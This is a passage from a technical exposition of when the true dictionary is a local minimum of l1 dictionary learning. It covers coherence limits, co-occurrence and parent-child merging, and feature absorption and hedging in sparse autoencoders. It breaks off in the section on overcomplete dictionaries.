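For the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, the second check is the older sufficient condition of Gribonval and Schnass, usually written $\mu_2 < 1-p$, where $\mu_2$ is the largest Euclidean length of any $m_k$. They obtained it from the bound $(\alpha-\beta)/\gamma$ described earlier. For random coefficients, $\alpha$ is about $Np(1-p)\sqrt{2/\pi}$, $\beta$ is about $p\sqrt{NK}$ and $\gamma$ is about $Np\sqrt{2/\pi}$. As $N$ grows, $\beta$ becomes negligible relative to $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, and the bound tends to $1-p$.

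The older condition is too strict because it replaces the polytope of the first-order test with the largest ball that fits inside it. For very sparse data the polytope is nearly a cube. In $K-1$ dimensions, the corners of a cube are $\sqrt{K-1}$ times as far from the centre as the faces, and the ball reaches only the faces. The ball therefore falls furthest short of the polytope in the direction of a corner, which is where $m_k$ points when an atom overlaps equally with all the others. Gribonval and Schnass suspected that a cube would work better. They also hoped to prove that a basis with too much coherence is almost never a local minimum, and the first of the two quick checks confirms this for unlimited data.

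### Cases with a simple answer

When each sample has one active atom, the dual norm is the largest inner product between two atoms. This is below 1 for any basis, and the limit is 1, so the true basis always passes, even if two atoms have an inner product of 0.99.

**Orthogonal atoms.** Every $m_k$ is zero, so the true basis passes for any $p$ below 1 or any $s$ below $K$.

Suppose one pair of atoms has inner product $\mu$ and all other pairs are orthogonal. Each $m_k$ then has at most one nonzero entry, and any nonzero $m_k$ has dual norm $|\mu|$ at every level of sparsity. In the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, the basis passes the test if $|\mu| < 1-p$, however many other atoms there are. The two atoms used earlier, with an inner product of 0.6, pass if $p$ is below 0.4.

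The hand calculation for these two atoms gave the same limit as a requirement on sample counts: more than three samples of each single-atom kind for every pair of two-atom samples. With exactly three of each, five samples use $a_2$, and $a_1$ has a zero coefficient in three of those five. That fraction, 0.6, equals the inner product of the atoms.

Gribonval and Schnass had found this boundary by experiment. They varied the inner product and the activity probability for two atoms in the plane, drew 100 sets of coefficients at each setting, and recorded how often the l1 cost lacked an expected minimum, had a spurious one, or had its global minimum in the wrong place. Errors were rare when $\mu < 1-p$, at least for small $p$ and enough samples. The condition can hold even when many samples lie off both lines. Wu and Yu plot 1,000 samples from two atoms with inner product 0.7 and $p = 0.2$, and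 samples are visibly scattered around the cross. The true basis still passes the test because $\mu = 0.7$ is below $1-p = 0.8$.

**Equal inner products.** Let every pair of atoms have the same inner product $\mu$. The most damaging tilt then moves all the other atoms equally relative to atom $k$. Averaging any tilt over all reorderings of the other atoms leaves the saving unchanged and cannot raise the cost, because $R$ is convex.

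For this equal tilt, the sum of the $K-1$ inner products gives a saving of $(K-1)\mu$. The cost is $R(z) = (K-1)/\sqrt{s}$, since each set of $s$ active entries has Euclidean length $\sqrt{s}$. The ratio is $\sqrt{s}\,|\mu|$, so in the s-sparse model the true basis passes if

$$\sqrt{s}\,|\mu| < 1-\frac{s-1}{K-1} .$$

In the Bernoulli-Gaussian model the number of active atoms varies, and the limit becomes

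$$|\mu| < (1-p)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\sqrt{B}}{\mathbb{E}B},$$

where $B$ is the number of active atoms among the $K-1$ others, a binomial random variable.

When all but one atom is active ($s = K-1$), the dual norm is the Euclidean length and the limit is $1/(K-1)$. For ten atoms with equal inner products, this allows $\mu$ up to only 0.037.

### A basis of 101 atoms

The table below, calculated from these formulas, gives the largest inner product, equal for all pairs of atoms, at which the true basis is still a local minimum when $K = 101$. The Bernoulli-Gaussian columns use $p = s/101$, so both models have the same average number of active atoms.

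| Average number of active atoms | s-sparse, exact limit | Bernoulli-Gaussian, exact limit | Bernoulli-Gaussian, older sufficient condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.769 | 0.099 |
| 5 | 0.429 | 0.415 | 0.095 |
| 25 | 0.152 | 0.151 | 0.075 |
| 50 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.050 |

With five active atoms, the exact s-sparse limit of 0.43 allows every pair of atoms to be as close as 65 degrees. The older condition, $10\mu < 1-p$, guarantees success only if they are at least 84.5 degrees apart. It hardly changes between one and 25 active atoms because only the factor $1-p$ depends on sparsity, and the Euclidean length of $m_k$ does not. By 50 active atoms, the polytope is much closer to a ball, and the older condition covers most of the true range.

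The fall from 0.43 to 0.15 comes mainly from the factor $\sqrt{s}$. Going from 5 to 25 active atoms multiplies $\sqrt{s}$ by 2.24, while $q$ falls only from 0.96 to 0.76.

A larger basis is easier to recover if the number of active atoms stays fixed, but harder if the fraction of active atoms stays fixed. With five active atoms, the limit on $\mu$ rises from 0.25 for ten atoms to 0.43 for 101, because two given atoms are active together less often. With half of the atoms active, the limit falls from 0.25 for ten atoms to 0.07 for a hundred. Wang and colleagues describe the first comparison, and Wu and Yu describe the second.

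### Bounds for an arbitrary basis

Most bases have unequal inner products, for which the dual norm usually has no closed formula. Wu and Yu express it as a second-order cone programme, a standard type of convex optimisation problem. The programme has one constraint for every possible set of active atoms, or about 75 million constraints for each atom when there are 101 atoms and five are active at a time. Wu and Yu therefore also give upper and lower bounds that need little more than sorting the inner products by size.

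The upper bound uses the cumulative coherence, here in its l2 form. For each atom, take its $s$ largest absolute inner products with other atoms, square them, add them up and take the square root. Call the largest result over all atoms $\mu_s$. The true basis passes in the s-sparse model if

$$\mu_s < 1-\frac{s-1}{K-1} .$$

The same calculation works in the Bernoulli-Gaussian model if we use $k = \lceil p(K-2)+1\rceil$ inner products instead of $s$ and put $1-p$ on the right-hand side.

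This follows from the duality between tilts and weights in the first-order test. With unlimited data, each possible set of active atoms gets its own vector of weights, and the dual norm is the smallest we can make the length of the longest vector. One allowed choice gives each set the corresponding entries of $m_k$. The longest vector then contains the $s$ largest entries of $m_k$, so the dual norm is at most the length of that vector.

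The lower bound comes from trying particular tilts. Tilt the $d$ atoms that overlap most with atom $k$, all by the same amount, and repeat for every $d$. In the s-sparse model, each choice gives

$$R^*(m_k) \;\geq\; \frac{s}{K-1}\cdot\frac{\text{sum of the } d \text{ largest } |M_{kj}|}{\mathbb{E}\sqrt{L}},$$

where $L$ is the number of the $d$ tilted atoms that are active when atom $k$ is off. If any of these values exceeds $1-\frac{s-1}{K-1}$, the true basis fails. Wu and Yu calculated $\mathbb{E}\sqrt{L}$ for all $d$ up to 2,000 in under a second on an ordinary laptop.

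For example, a dictionary might have ten atoms, where atom 1 has inner products 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 with atoms 2, 3 and 4, and all other pairs are orthogonal. Atom 1 has the largest dual norm, so it determines the result. Its three nonzero inner products have Euclidean length 0.51, which is the upper bound whenever three or more atoms are active.

- With five active atoms, the limit is $1 - 4/9 = 0.56$. The upper bound is lower, so the basis passes.
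- With seven active atoms, the limit is $1 - 6/9 = 0.33$. The inner product of 0.4 alone exceeds it, so the basis fails.
- With six active atoms, the limit is 0.444. The upper bound is 0.51, and the best lower bound, from tilting atoms 2 and 3 together, is 0.428. The bounds do not settle this case. Solving the maximisation numerically gives 0.439, so the basis passes by a very small margin.

In the s-sparse model with equal inner products, both bounds match the exact value. They are also close in the Bernoulli-Gaussian model. With 101 atoms and an average of five active, the upper bound guarantees success for $\mu$ below 0.388, and the lower bound guarantees failure above 0.427. The exact limit is 0.415.

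The bounds leave a wider gap for a basis that Gribonval and Schnass use as an example. It takes half of its atoms from one orthonormal basis and half from another that is as incoherent with the first as possible, so atoms from different halves have inner products of size $1/\sqrt{K}$. Every $m_k$ has Euclidean length $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$, so the older condition requires $p$ below 0.29. For large $K$, the upper bound based on sorted inner products raises this limit to 0.38, and the exact theorem gives 0.5. Gribonval and Schnass also report 0.5, but only because they omit a square root when calculating the length.

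### How many active atoms a given coherence allows

Often the only known property of a dictionary is its coherence $\mu$. The $s$ largest inner products of an atom have a Euclidean length of at most $\sqrt{s}\,\mu$, so every basis with coherence $\mu$ passes in the s-sparse model if

$$\sqrt{s}\,\mu < 1 - \frac{s-1}{K-1} .$$

When $s$ is small compared with $K$, the right side is close to 1 and the condition is roughly $s < 1/\mu^2$. Halving the coherence therefore allows about four times as many active atoms.

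The square arises because decreases and increases in the $\ell_1$ norm grow at different rates with the number of active atoms, $s$. Suppose every pair of atoms has inner product $\mu$, and we tilt every atom except atom $k$ slightly away from atom $k$. In each sample, the active coefficients shrink in proportion to $\mu$, which lowers the norm by an amount proportional to $s\mu$. If atom $k$ was inactive, its coefficient becomes a sum of $s$ small contributions with random signs. These partly cancel, so they raise the norm only in proportion to $\sqrt{s}$. The decrease overtakes the increase when $s\mu$ reaches about $\sqrt{s}$, or $s$ reaches about $1/\mu^2$.

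For a basis of 1,000 atoms with coherence 0.1, the condition guarantees success with up to 84 active atoms per sample. The approximation $1/\mu^2$ gives 100 because it leaves out how often two atoms are active together. The older condition cannot hold for a basis of more than 100 atoms if all the inner products equal 0.1, however sparse the coefficients are.

Wu and Yu show that no better order than $\mu^{-2}$ is possible from coherence alone, because bases with equal inner products reach this limit. A particular basis may pass the test with far more active atoms. If only one pair among the 1,000 atoms has an inner product of 0.1 and all other pairs are orthogonal, the true basis passes with as many as 900 active atoms. The bounds based on sorted inner products are therefore better for someone who knows the whole dictionary. Wang and colleagues derive the same limit for equal inner products,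 although their remark that it approaches $s < 1/\sqrt{\mu}$ for large $K$ should read $s < 1/\mu^2$.

### Why occasional dense samples matter

The Bernoulli-Gaussian limit in the table is never above the s-sparse limit, even though both models have the same average number of active atoms. The difference comes from Bernoulli-Gaussian samples with unusually many active atoms, which Gribonval and Schnass call non-sparse outliers.

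Under the equal tilt, a sample with one active atom contributes a saving of $\mu$ and a cost of 1, while a sample with nine contributes a saving of $9\mu$ and a cost of only 3. If half of the samples have one active atom and half have nine, the average saving is $5\mu$ and the average cost is 2. If every sample had exactly five, the saving would still be $5\mu$, but the cost would be $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. For a fixed mean number of active atoms, variation between samples therefore leaves the average saving unchanged and lowers the average cost of moving away from the truth. Wu and Yu prove this in general with Jensen's inequality, which applies because the square root is concave.

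The effect is largest when very few atoms are active. With exactly one active atom per sample, any basis passes. When Bernoulli-Gaussian samples have one active atom on average, about a quarter have two or more, and the limit for 101 atoms with equal inner products drops from 1 to 0.77. For general bases at the same average sparsity, Wu and Yu show that no basis with coherence above $1 - 1/K$ passes under the Bernoulli-Gaussian model.

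They also note that the difference between the models fades as $K$ grows with $s/K$ fixed, because the number of active atoms grows too and varies less relative to its average. If that average stays at one, adding more atoms to the basis does not help, and the limit for equal inner products remains near 0.77.

### Checking the boundary by simulation

Wu and Yu tested the theorem with the simulation mentioned earlier, in which an optimiser starts at the true dictionary and may drift away. They gave every pair of the ten atoms the same inner product. They varied $\mu$ and the sparsity over a grid and generated ten batches of 2,000 samples at every grid point. The optimiser came from SPAMS, a sparse coding package. They measured the drift as the square root of the summed squared differences between the entries of the learned and true dictionaries, and averaged it over the ten batches.

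For Bernoulli-Gaussian coefficients, the errors closely followed the predicted boundary, which passes through $\mu = 0.54$ at $p = 0.2$ and $\mu = 0.23$ at $p = 0.5$. The older sufficient condition gives 0.27 and 0.17 at the same values of $p$, well inside the region where the optimiser stayed near the true dictionary. Wu and Yu repeated the simulations with 20 and 50 atoms.

Every run started at the true dictionary, so the experiment does not test whether an optimiser would find it from a random start. The program also minimises only an approximation of the theorem's objective. Wang and colleagues explain that alternating minimisation cannot work with an exact reconstruction constraint, because fixing the codes also fixes the dictionary, so neither can be updated. Practical programs therefore relax the constraint, which can shift the solution. The close match with the predicted curve suggests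 that the relaxation had little effect in these simulations.

### What the theorem assumes

The simple form of the theorem depends on several properties of the random models. Some matter much more than others.

Random signs remove the first part of $u_k$. If the coefficients were all positive, as in many sparse autoencoders, that part would remain and could cancel or reinforce the effect of the overlaps. Evenly spread activity makes $q$ the same for every pair of atoms. If two atoms tend to be active together, one is off less often when the other is on, so the true dictionary has less protection against tilts that mix them.

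The norm $R$, and therefore the exact numbers in the table, depends on the Gaussian distribution. Wang and colleagues allow other distributions with a density, such as the Laplacian with added exact zeros, but each requires its own norm. Wu and Yu warn that these norms may be even harder to compute. Differences in the scale of the atoms' coefficients don't change the result. If the coefficients of atom $j$ are ten times as large, tilting that atom makes both the decrease and the increase in the $\ell_1$ objective ten times as large, so the maximum of their ratio over all tilts stays the same.

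The theorem also requires noiseless samples, exact zeros and as many atoms as dimensions. With an overcomplete dictionary, the expected cost no longer has the closed form that the proof relies on. With finitely many samples, the same inequalities hold with high probability once they include a margin for sampling error.

Wang and colleagues write that the two Gaussian models "have little hope to hold for any real data". The limits in the table are exact for those models, but a real data set with the same coherence and average sparsity can have a different limit. Failures of the assumptions about signs and joint activity are the most likely to change it, because they directly affect both the decrease and the increase in the l1 objective that come from perturbing the dictionary, and these effects do not average out with more data.

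## Features that occur together: when l1 prefers a merged atom

Wu and Yu's limits assume that coefficients have random signs and that atoms become active independently. Many real features don't meet these assumptions. For example, a photograph of a saddle usually also shows a horse, and neither can be present in a negative amount. For data like these, the l1 objective can be lower for a dictionary in which one atom is a mixture of two true atoms than for the true dictionary.

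### The co-occurrence rule

The two-atom test holds for any coefficients, so it also covers positive ones. Suppose every nonzero coefficient equals 1. The sum of $x_2\,\mathrm{sign}(x_1)$ then counts the samples that use both atoms, $\|x^2\|_1$ counts the samples that use atom 2, and the right side of the test counts the samples that use atom 2 without atom 1. Dividing by the number of samples that use atom 2 gives

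$$\big|P(1\mid 2)-\mu\big| \;<\; 1-P(1\mid 2),$$

where $P(1\mid 2)$ is the share of atom 2's samples in which atom 1 is active too. As before, the true pair must also pass with 1 and 2 swapped. The rule is a derivation from the condition of Gribonval and Schnass, with positive unit coefficients substituted.

The sign of $\mu$ matters in this rule. Earlier, flipping one atom could always make $\mu$ positive, but here it would also make that atom's positive coefficients negative.

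Since $\mu$ is below 1, the inequality can fail only if the atoms occur together too often. It simplifies to

$$P(1\mid 2) \;<\; \frac{1+\mu}{2}.$$

For orthogonal atoms the limit is one half, so each atom must appear without the other in more than half of its samples. If the positive coefficients vary in size, $P(1\mid 2)$ becomes the share of atom 2's total coefficient that comes from samples that also contain atom 1.

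With random signs, the corresponding condition is $|\mu| < 1 - P(1\mid 2)$. The table compares the highest co-occurrence that each condition allows.

| Inner product of the two atoms | Limit on co-occurrence, random signs | Limit on co-occurrence, positive coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

When the coefficients have random signs, overlapping atoms tend to move apart, because their differences need codes with a large l1 norm. When the coefficients are positive, every sample that uses both atoms lies between them, so moving one atom towards the other lowers the l1 norm of the code. This reduction is smaller when the atoms already overlap, which is why a positive inner product raises the limit in the last column.

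Positive signs alone can even help. In a basis where every pair of atoms has inner product $\mu$ and each atom is active independently with probability $p$, the largest ratio in the first-order test with positive coefficients is $|p-\mu|/(1-p)$, whatever the number of atoms. For 101 atoms with five active on average, the true basis passes at any positive $\mu$ below 1, whereas with random signs it fails above 0.415. Positive contributions to a zero coefficient add up instead of partly cancelling, so a tilt raises the l1 objective more. This advantage depends on the atoms being active independently.

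### A parent and its child

The condition fails most clearly when one feature never occurs without another. Let $a_1$ be a parent, such as "animal", and $a_2$ an orthogonal child, such as "dog". Suppose 100 samples contain the parent and 20 of these also contain the child, all with coefficient 1. The condition holds easily in one ordering, because the child is present in only a fifth of the parent's samples, but fails in the other, where it requires $1 < 0$ because the parent is present in all of the child's samples.

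To see the failure directly, tilt the child's atom towards the parent by an angle $t$. The new atom is $\cos t\, a_2 + \sin t\, a_1$, and the joint sample $a_1 + a_2$ needs $1/\cos t$ of it plus $1-\tan t$ of the parent. Its l1 norm changes from 2 to

$$\frac{1}{\cos t} + 1 - \tan t .$$

At $t = 0.1$ radians, about 6 degrees, the l1 norm of the coefficients for a sample with both features is 1.905. It keeps falling until 45 degrees, where it reaches 1.414. The parent's coefficient is zero there and would become negative beyond it. Samples with the parent alone still have an l1 norm of 1, so at 45 degrees the total over the 100 samples has fallen from 120 to about 108.

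Reconstruction stays perfect along the whole path and no coefficient becomes negative, so neither a reconstruction check nor a non-negativity constraint would reveal or prevent the change. The true dictionary is not a local minimum, and more data of the same kind cannot make it one.

At 45 degrees the second atom is $(a_1+a_2)/\sqrt2$, the direction of "animal and dog" together. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, reports that a research agenda called MAIS proves a global version of this result. In that version, for two nested features and optimal codes, the best dictionary has one atom on the parent and one on the normalised joint direction.

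### When the child sometimes occurs alone

Let the parent be present in a share $c$ of the child's samples, and let the child occur alone in the rest. A sample with only the child now needs $1/\cos t$ of the tilted atom and $-\tan t$ of the parent, to cancel the part of the parent that the tilted atom brings with it. Averaged over the child's samples, the cost for tilts of up to 45 degrees is

$$c + \frac{1}{\cos t} + (1-2c)\tan t .$$

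Its slope at $t=0$ is $1-2c$, so the true dictionary is stable against this tilt if the child occurs alone in more than half of its samples, as the rule requires.

Above that limit, the merger is gradual. With the parent's atom held fixed, the objective is lowest where $\sin t = 2c-1$, which gives a tilt of 11.5 degrees at $c = 0.6$ and 30 degrees at $c = 0.75$. From $c \approx 0.85$ upwards, the child's atom reaches the joint direction, even though up to 15% of the child's samples do not contain the parent.

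This calculation allows negative coefficients, which the codes of a sparse autoencoder cannot have. If the codes must be non-negative and reconstruction must be exact, a single child-only sample blocks the tilt. But sparse autoencoders usually accept some reconstruction error. For a small tilt $t$, the error on child-only samples grows with $t^2$, while the reduction in the l1 penalty on joint samples grows with $t$, so some tilt always lowers the objective. Under the Lasso objective with a small penalty $\lambda$, setting the two slopes equal puts the child's atom about $\lambda c/(1-c)$ radians from its true direction. This angle is $\lambda$ when $c$ is 0.5 and $19\lambda$ when $c$ is 0.95.

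### Feature absorption

Researchers have encountered the parent-and-child problem when training sparse autoencoders. The hidden units of a sparse autoencoder are called latents. Each latent has an encoder, which computes its coefficient for a given input, and a decoder vector, which acts as an atom. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found latents that seemed to track a general concept but did not activate on particular examples of it. A more specific latent activated instead and supplied the general concept's direction. They called this effect "feature absorption".

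A controlled experiment used four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions, all with magnitude 1. Feature 0 was active in 25% of samples and the other three in 5% each. When the features were independent, an autoencoder with four latents and an l1 penalty, trained on 100 million samples, recovered all four. When feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, still at an overall rate of 5%, the decoder vector of feature 1's latent became the sum of features 0 and 1, and feature 0's latent switched off whenever feature 1 was present. The autoencoder still recovered the two independent features correctly.

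Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the sparsity loss without harming reconstruction. In their proof, the absorbing decoder vector can grow longer than 1, so the sparsity loss on a joint sample falls from 2 to 1. With unit-length atoms it falls only to 1.414, but the initial slope is the same, so the conclusion still holds.

In one variant of the experiment, the parent's magnitude varied from sample to sample. When parent and child both had magnitude 1, the child's latent had a coefficient of 1.27 and the parent's latent 0.22, which match the formulas $1/\cos t$ and $1-\tan t$ at a tilt of 38 degrees. At the same tilt, the parent's latent should have a coefficient of 0.12 when the parent's magnitude is 0.90 and zero when it is 0.75, and both match the reported codes. The tilt probably stops short of 45 degrees because samples with a weak parent would otherwise need a negative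 coefficient on the parent's latent.

In the other variant, the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time. Joint samples had coefficients of 1.05 and 0.67, and child-only samples had 0.95, which fits a tilt of about 18 degrees. The co-occurrence rule correctly predicts that the true dictionary is unstable at 95%, but the size of the tilt is harder to explain. Signed codes with exact reconstruction would give 45 degrees, and the estimate for non-negative codes gives far less than one degree at the stated penalty of 0.00003. Training may have stopped before reaching the minimum, or the software may scale the penalty differently.

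Language models show the same pattern. In a public autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). It did not fire on "short", but a latent specific to that word did. The second latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the second latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

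*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reproduces the problem in a toy model whose features form a tree. The parent and child latents of a standard autoencoder overlap strongly in this model.

Sparsity measures other than the l1 norm can also favor absorption. Chanin and colleagues observed it in an autoencoder that has no l1 penalty and instead fixes the average number of active latents. In that experiment, the parent was active in 40% of samples and the child in 60% of those samples. Because the average is fixed, using one merged atom for both features leaves more active latents for other features, which improves reconstruction.

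Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a threshold for a related merger under a penalty that charges $\lambda$ for each nonzero coefficient. In their model, every child's atom is a shared parent direction plus an orthogonal part of length $\alpha$ that belongs to that child alone. Coding $k$ active children separately costs $\lambda k$. Coding them all with the parent direction costs $\lambda$ plus a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$, so the single atom is cheaper when

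$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the threshold is 2 for two active children and 1.33 for four. Unlike absorption, this merger discards information, because the reconstruction no longer shows which children were active. The formula agreed with simulations to within 15% in all 30 settings, but the simulations compared the same two costs, so they were almost certain to agree. In a more demanding test on trained autoencoders with a fixed number of active latents, the predicted transition was correct to within one active latent in 12 of 16 settings.

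### Feature hedging: mixing caused by too few latents

A mixed atom can have causes other than the sparsity penalty. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained autoencoders with a single latent on data with two orthogonal features. The first feature was active in 25% of samples. When the second feature was independent of the first, the latent matched the first exactly. When the second feature occurred only with the first, in 20% of the first feature's samples, the latent also included some of the second feature, and its cosine similarity with the second was about a quarter of its similarity with the first.

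Reconstruction error explains this mixture. A single direction cannot reproduce both features, and the direction with the smallest squared error is the leading eigenvector of the data's second-moment matrix (the matrix of average products between coordinates). For these probabilities, it leans about 13 degrees towards the second feature, a ratio of 0.24, which is very close to the experimental result. The parent-and-child example had enough atoms for perfect reconstruction at every tilt, so squared error had no effect there.

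The l1 penalty also affects the two problems differently. A higher penalty did not remove hedging from the parent-and-child data, because adding some of the child to the latent does not make it fire more often. With features that were only positively correlated, hedging appeared at a penalty of 0.001 but not at 0.1. With anti-correlated features, the latent contained a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty did not remove that either. The co-occurrence rule cannot explain this result, since rare co-occurrence only makes the true atoms more stable.

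With two latents, the autoencoder recovered both the positively correlated and the anti-correlated features, as the rule also predicts. In the positively correlated data, the second feature had a 20% chance of appearing when the first was present and a 10% chance when it was absent. The first feature was present in 40% of the samples containing the second, below the rule's limit of one half.

| Data | Latents | Highest conditional probability | Rule's prediction | Trained result |
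|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent features | 4 | 0.25 | truth stable | recovered |
| Child only with parent | 4 | 1.00 | truth unstable | absorbed |
| Child with parent 95% of the time | 4 | 0.95 | truth unstable | partly absorbed |
| Positively correlated pair | 2 | 0.40 | truth stable | recovered |
| Anti-correlated pair | 2 | 0.14 | truth stable | recovered |
| Child only with parent | 1 | 1.00 | none, too few atoms | mixed by hedging |

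None of these experiments has a conditional probability between 0.40 and 0.95, so they support the direction of the rule without locating its boundary.

Widening an autoencoder reduces hedging but makes absorption more common. Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 latents, continuing training, and checking how far the old decoder vectors moved along the new ones. Hedging was far worse in narrow autoencoders, particularly those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still occurred at the largest width, 65,536. Absorption increases with width because a child feature needs its own latent before that latent can absorb the parent. Setting the number of active latents too low causes a similar mixing of correlated features, and *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) also traces this to reconstruction error.

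### Composed features

Features can also occur together without either one implying the other. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) imitated objects that always have a colour and a shape. Each sample contained one of two "colours" and one of two "shapes", with all four combinations equally likely. A small network compressed the samples into two dimensions, placing the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis. The researchers then trained autoencoders with unit-length decoder vectors on these points.

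The autoencoders mostly learned the diagonals, which represent combinations such as "red square". When colour and shape always had equal magnitudes, only one of five autoencoders in the main comparison found any of the original features. When the magnitudes varied independently, the autoencoders found the combinations almost every time, across a wide range of penalties and learning rates.

Four atoms in two dimensions are overcomplete, so the two-atom rule does not apply, but the l1 costs are easy to compare. With equal magnitudes, a combination atom reduces the cost of a sample by 29%. With independent magnitudes spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the average cost is 1 for the original atoms and 0.943 for the diagonals. The l1 penalty therefore favours the combinations in both cases. This does not explain why the autoencoders found the combinations more cleanly in the second case, where they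 reduce the cost much less.

In a further experiment, 75% of the samples contained only one feature. More autoencoders found the original features, but many still did not, and Anders and colleagues blame the l1 penalty for this as well. The remaining failures look more like poor optimisation, because the original atoms now have a lower l1 penalty than the diagonals. If the network keeps the same cross-shaped arrangement, the penalty is 0.625 per sample for the original atoms and 0.766 for the diagonals. The original atoms have the lower penalty of the two once single-feature samples make up more than about 22% of the data. One commenter on the post had already noticed that many of the autoencoders did not reach the best solution for their own training objective.

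### A test with 256 features

Merging looks almost inevitable in toy models with a handful of features. Plascencia tested merging on a larger scale, with 256 features in 64 dimensions arranged as 128 potential parent-and-child pairs. Independent features were each active in one in 32 samples. In a nested pair, the child appeared only with its parent, in one in 1,024 samples. Positive coefficients ranged from 1 to 2, and the share of nested pairs varied from none to all.

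Across 200 training runs in ten settings, no autoencoder recovered the full dictionary and no latent met the criterion for a merged pair. In every setting, an average of at most 3.6% of the true features had a closely matching latent of their own. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the codes had 10 to 28 times the true density of active coefficients. Another 3,300 runs with a faster optimiser covered all 165 planned settings and again produced no full recoveries or merged pairs. Doubling the training time in one setting barely changed the results.

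These autoencoders failed even when no pairs were nested, so co-occurrence cannot be the main cause. In the 3,300 runs, the best match rate was 4.6% without nesting and 4.5% when every pair was nested. Nested children were also much rarer than other features, so the experiment changed two things at once, but neither had much effect. The dictionary was heavily overcomplete, and a simple encoder computed the codes, whereas the MAIS proof assumes optimal codes for two features. The parent-and-child calculation shows that merging lowers the l1 objective, but these runs never came close enough to the true dictionary for this to matter.

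### Is the merged atom wrong?

In the parent-and-child example, every sample contains either the parent alone or the parent with the child. The merged dictionary has one atom for each case, so it describes every sample with one coefficient, whereas the true dictionary needs two when the child is present. Someone who saw only the data and wanted the sparsest exact description would therefore choose the merged dictionary, whether they measured sparsity by l1 or by counting nonzeros. Calling $a_2$ the true atom requires knowing how the samples were generated.

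A commenter on the post by Anders and colleagues made this argument about the colour and shape data, calling the learned diagonals "a success of the SAE". The points don't identify the axes the researchers had in mind, and another set of features could have generated the same points. Anders accepted a related criticism of the equal-magnitude data, whose points all lie on the diagonals, and agreed that the features in it were not the intended ones. The objection is weaker when many samples contain only one feature, because those samples lie on the original axes.

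Whether a merged atom is acceptable also depends on its use. An atom for "short" that includes "starts with S" loses no information about the data, because the word always starts with S. The network also uses the "starts with S" part of the atom. When Chanin and colleagues deleted the "short" latent in a first-letter spelling test, the model's preference for the correct letter fell sharply, and this effect disappeared if they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent. But anyone who uses the main "starts with S" latent to detect such words will miss "short" and every other word whose own latent has absorbed the letter. The same gap in a latent for deceptive behaviour would be much more serious, and looking only at the examples on which the latent fires would not reveal it.

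## Dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions

The first-order test and Wu and Yu's limits apply when the dictionary is a basis. With more atoms than dimensions, each sample has many codes. The l1 objective uses the one with the smallest l1 norm, which may not be the true code. Tilting the atoms can also lower the objective in ways that the first-order test leaves out.

### The true code must be the cheapest

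Three atoms in the plane at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees satisfy $a_1 + a_3 = a_2$. If a sample's true code is (1, 0, 1), that code has an l1 norm of 2, but the code (0, 1, 0) produces the same sample with a norm of 1. The two codes differ by (1, −1, 1), which the dictionary $D_0$ maps to zero. The vectors that $D_0$ maps to zero form its null space, and adding any of them to a code leaves the sample unchanged.

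The true coefficients (1, 1, 0) don't have this problem. Adding $c$ times (1, −1, 1) gives a norm of $|1+c| + |1-c| + |c|$, which is at least $2 + |c|$, so the true code is the cheapest. In general, a code $x$ is the unique l1 minimum exactly when every nonzero null-space vector $v$ satisfies

$$\Big|\sum_{k:\,x_k\neq 0}\mathrm{sign}(x_k)\,v_k\Big| \;<\; \sum_{k:\,x_k=0}|v_k| .$$

If a sample violates this condition, whether the true dictionary is a local minimum can depend on how the problem is stated. Gribonval and Schnass distinguish between minimising over dictionaries alone, where each sample takes a code with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, and minimising jointly over dictionaries and codes. The two problems are equivalent for a basis. With more atoms than dimensions, the true dictionary and codes are not a joint local minimum if even one sample has a code with a strictly smaller $\ell_1$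 norm, because the code can move towards it along the null space while the dictionary stays fixed. The true dictionary might still be a local minimum of the dictionary-only problem, with other codes. If every true code is the unique code with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm for its sample, the two problems agree on whether $D_0$ is a local minimum, because a small tilt of the dictionary changes these codes only slightly.

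When each sample has one active atom, the true dictionary is a global minimum, however many atoms it has and however much they overlap. The atoms have length one, so by the triangle inequality no code can have an l1 norm smaller than the length of the sample, and the true code attains that length.

### Why the ratio test is no longer enough

Suppose the true codes have the smallest l1 norm of all codes that reproduce the signals with the true dictionary. The condition of Gribonval and Schnass is then still necessary, so the true dictionary cannot be a local minimum if a ratio $\rho_k$ is above 1. They conjectured but did not prove that a ratio below some threshold sufficiently smaller than 1 guarantees a local minimum, under additional assumptions relating the sparsity of the codes to the null space.

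A small example shows that a threshold of 1 is too high. It uses the same three atoms, with 30 samples equal to $a_1$, 10 equal to $a_2$, 10 equal to $a_3$ and 15 equal to $a_1 + a_2$. Each sample's true code is its unique code with the smallest l1 norm, and the three ratios are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.875, so the dictionary passes the ratio test. But rotating $a_2$ towards $a_1$ by 0.1 radians lowers the total l1 norm from 80 to about 79.75.

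The test misses this because it corrects the codes of all samples in the same way. After the rotation, a sample that uses $a_2$ can compensate either by using less of $a_1$ or by adding some $a_3$. The table gives the change in l1 norm per radian for small rotations.

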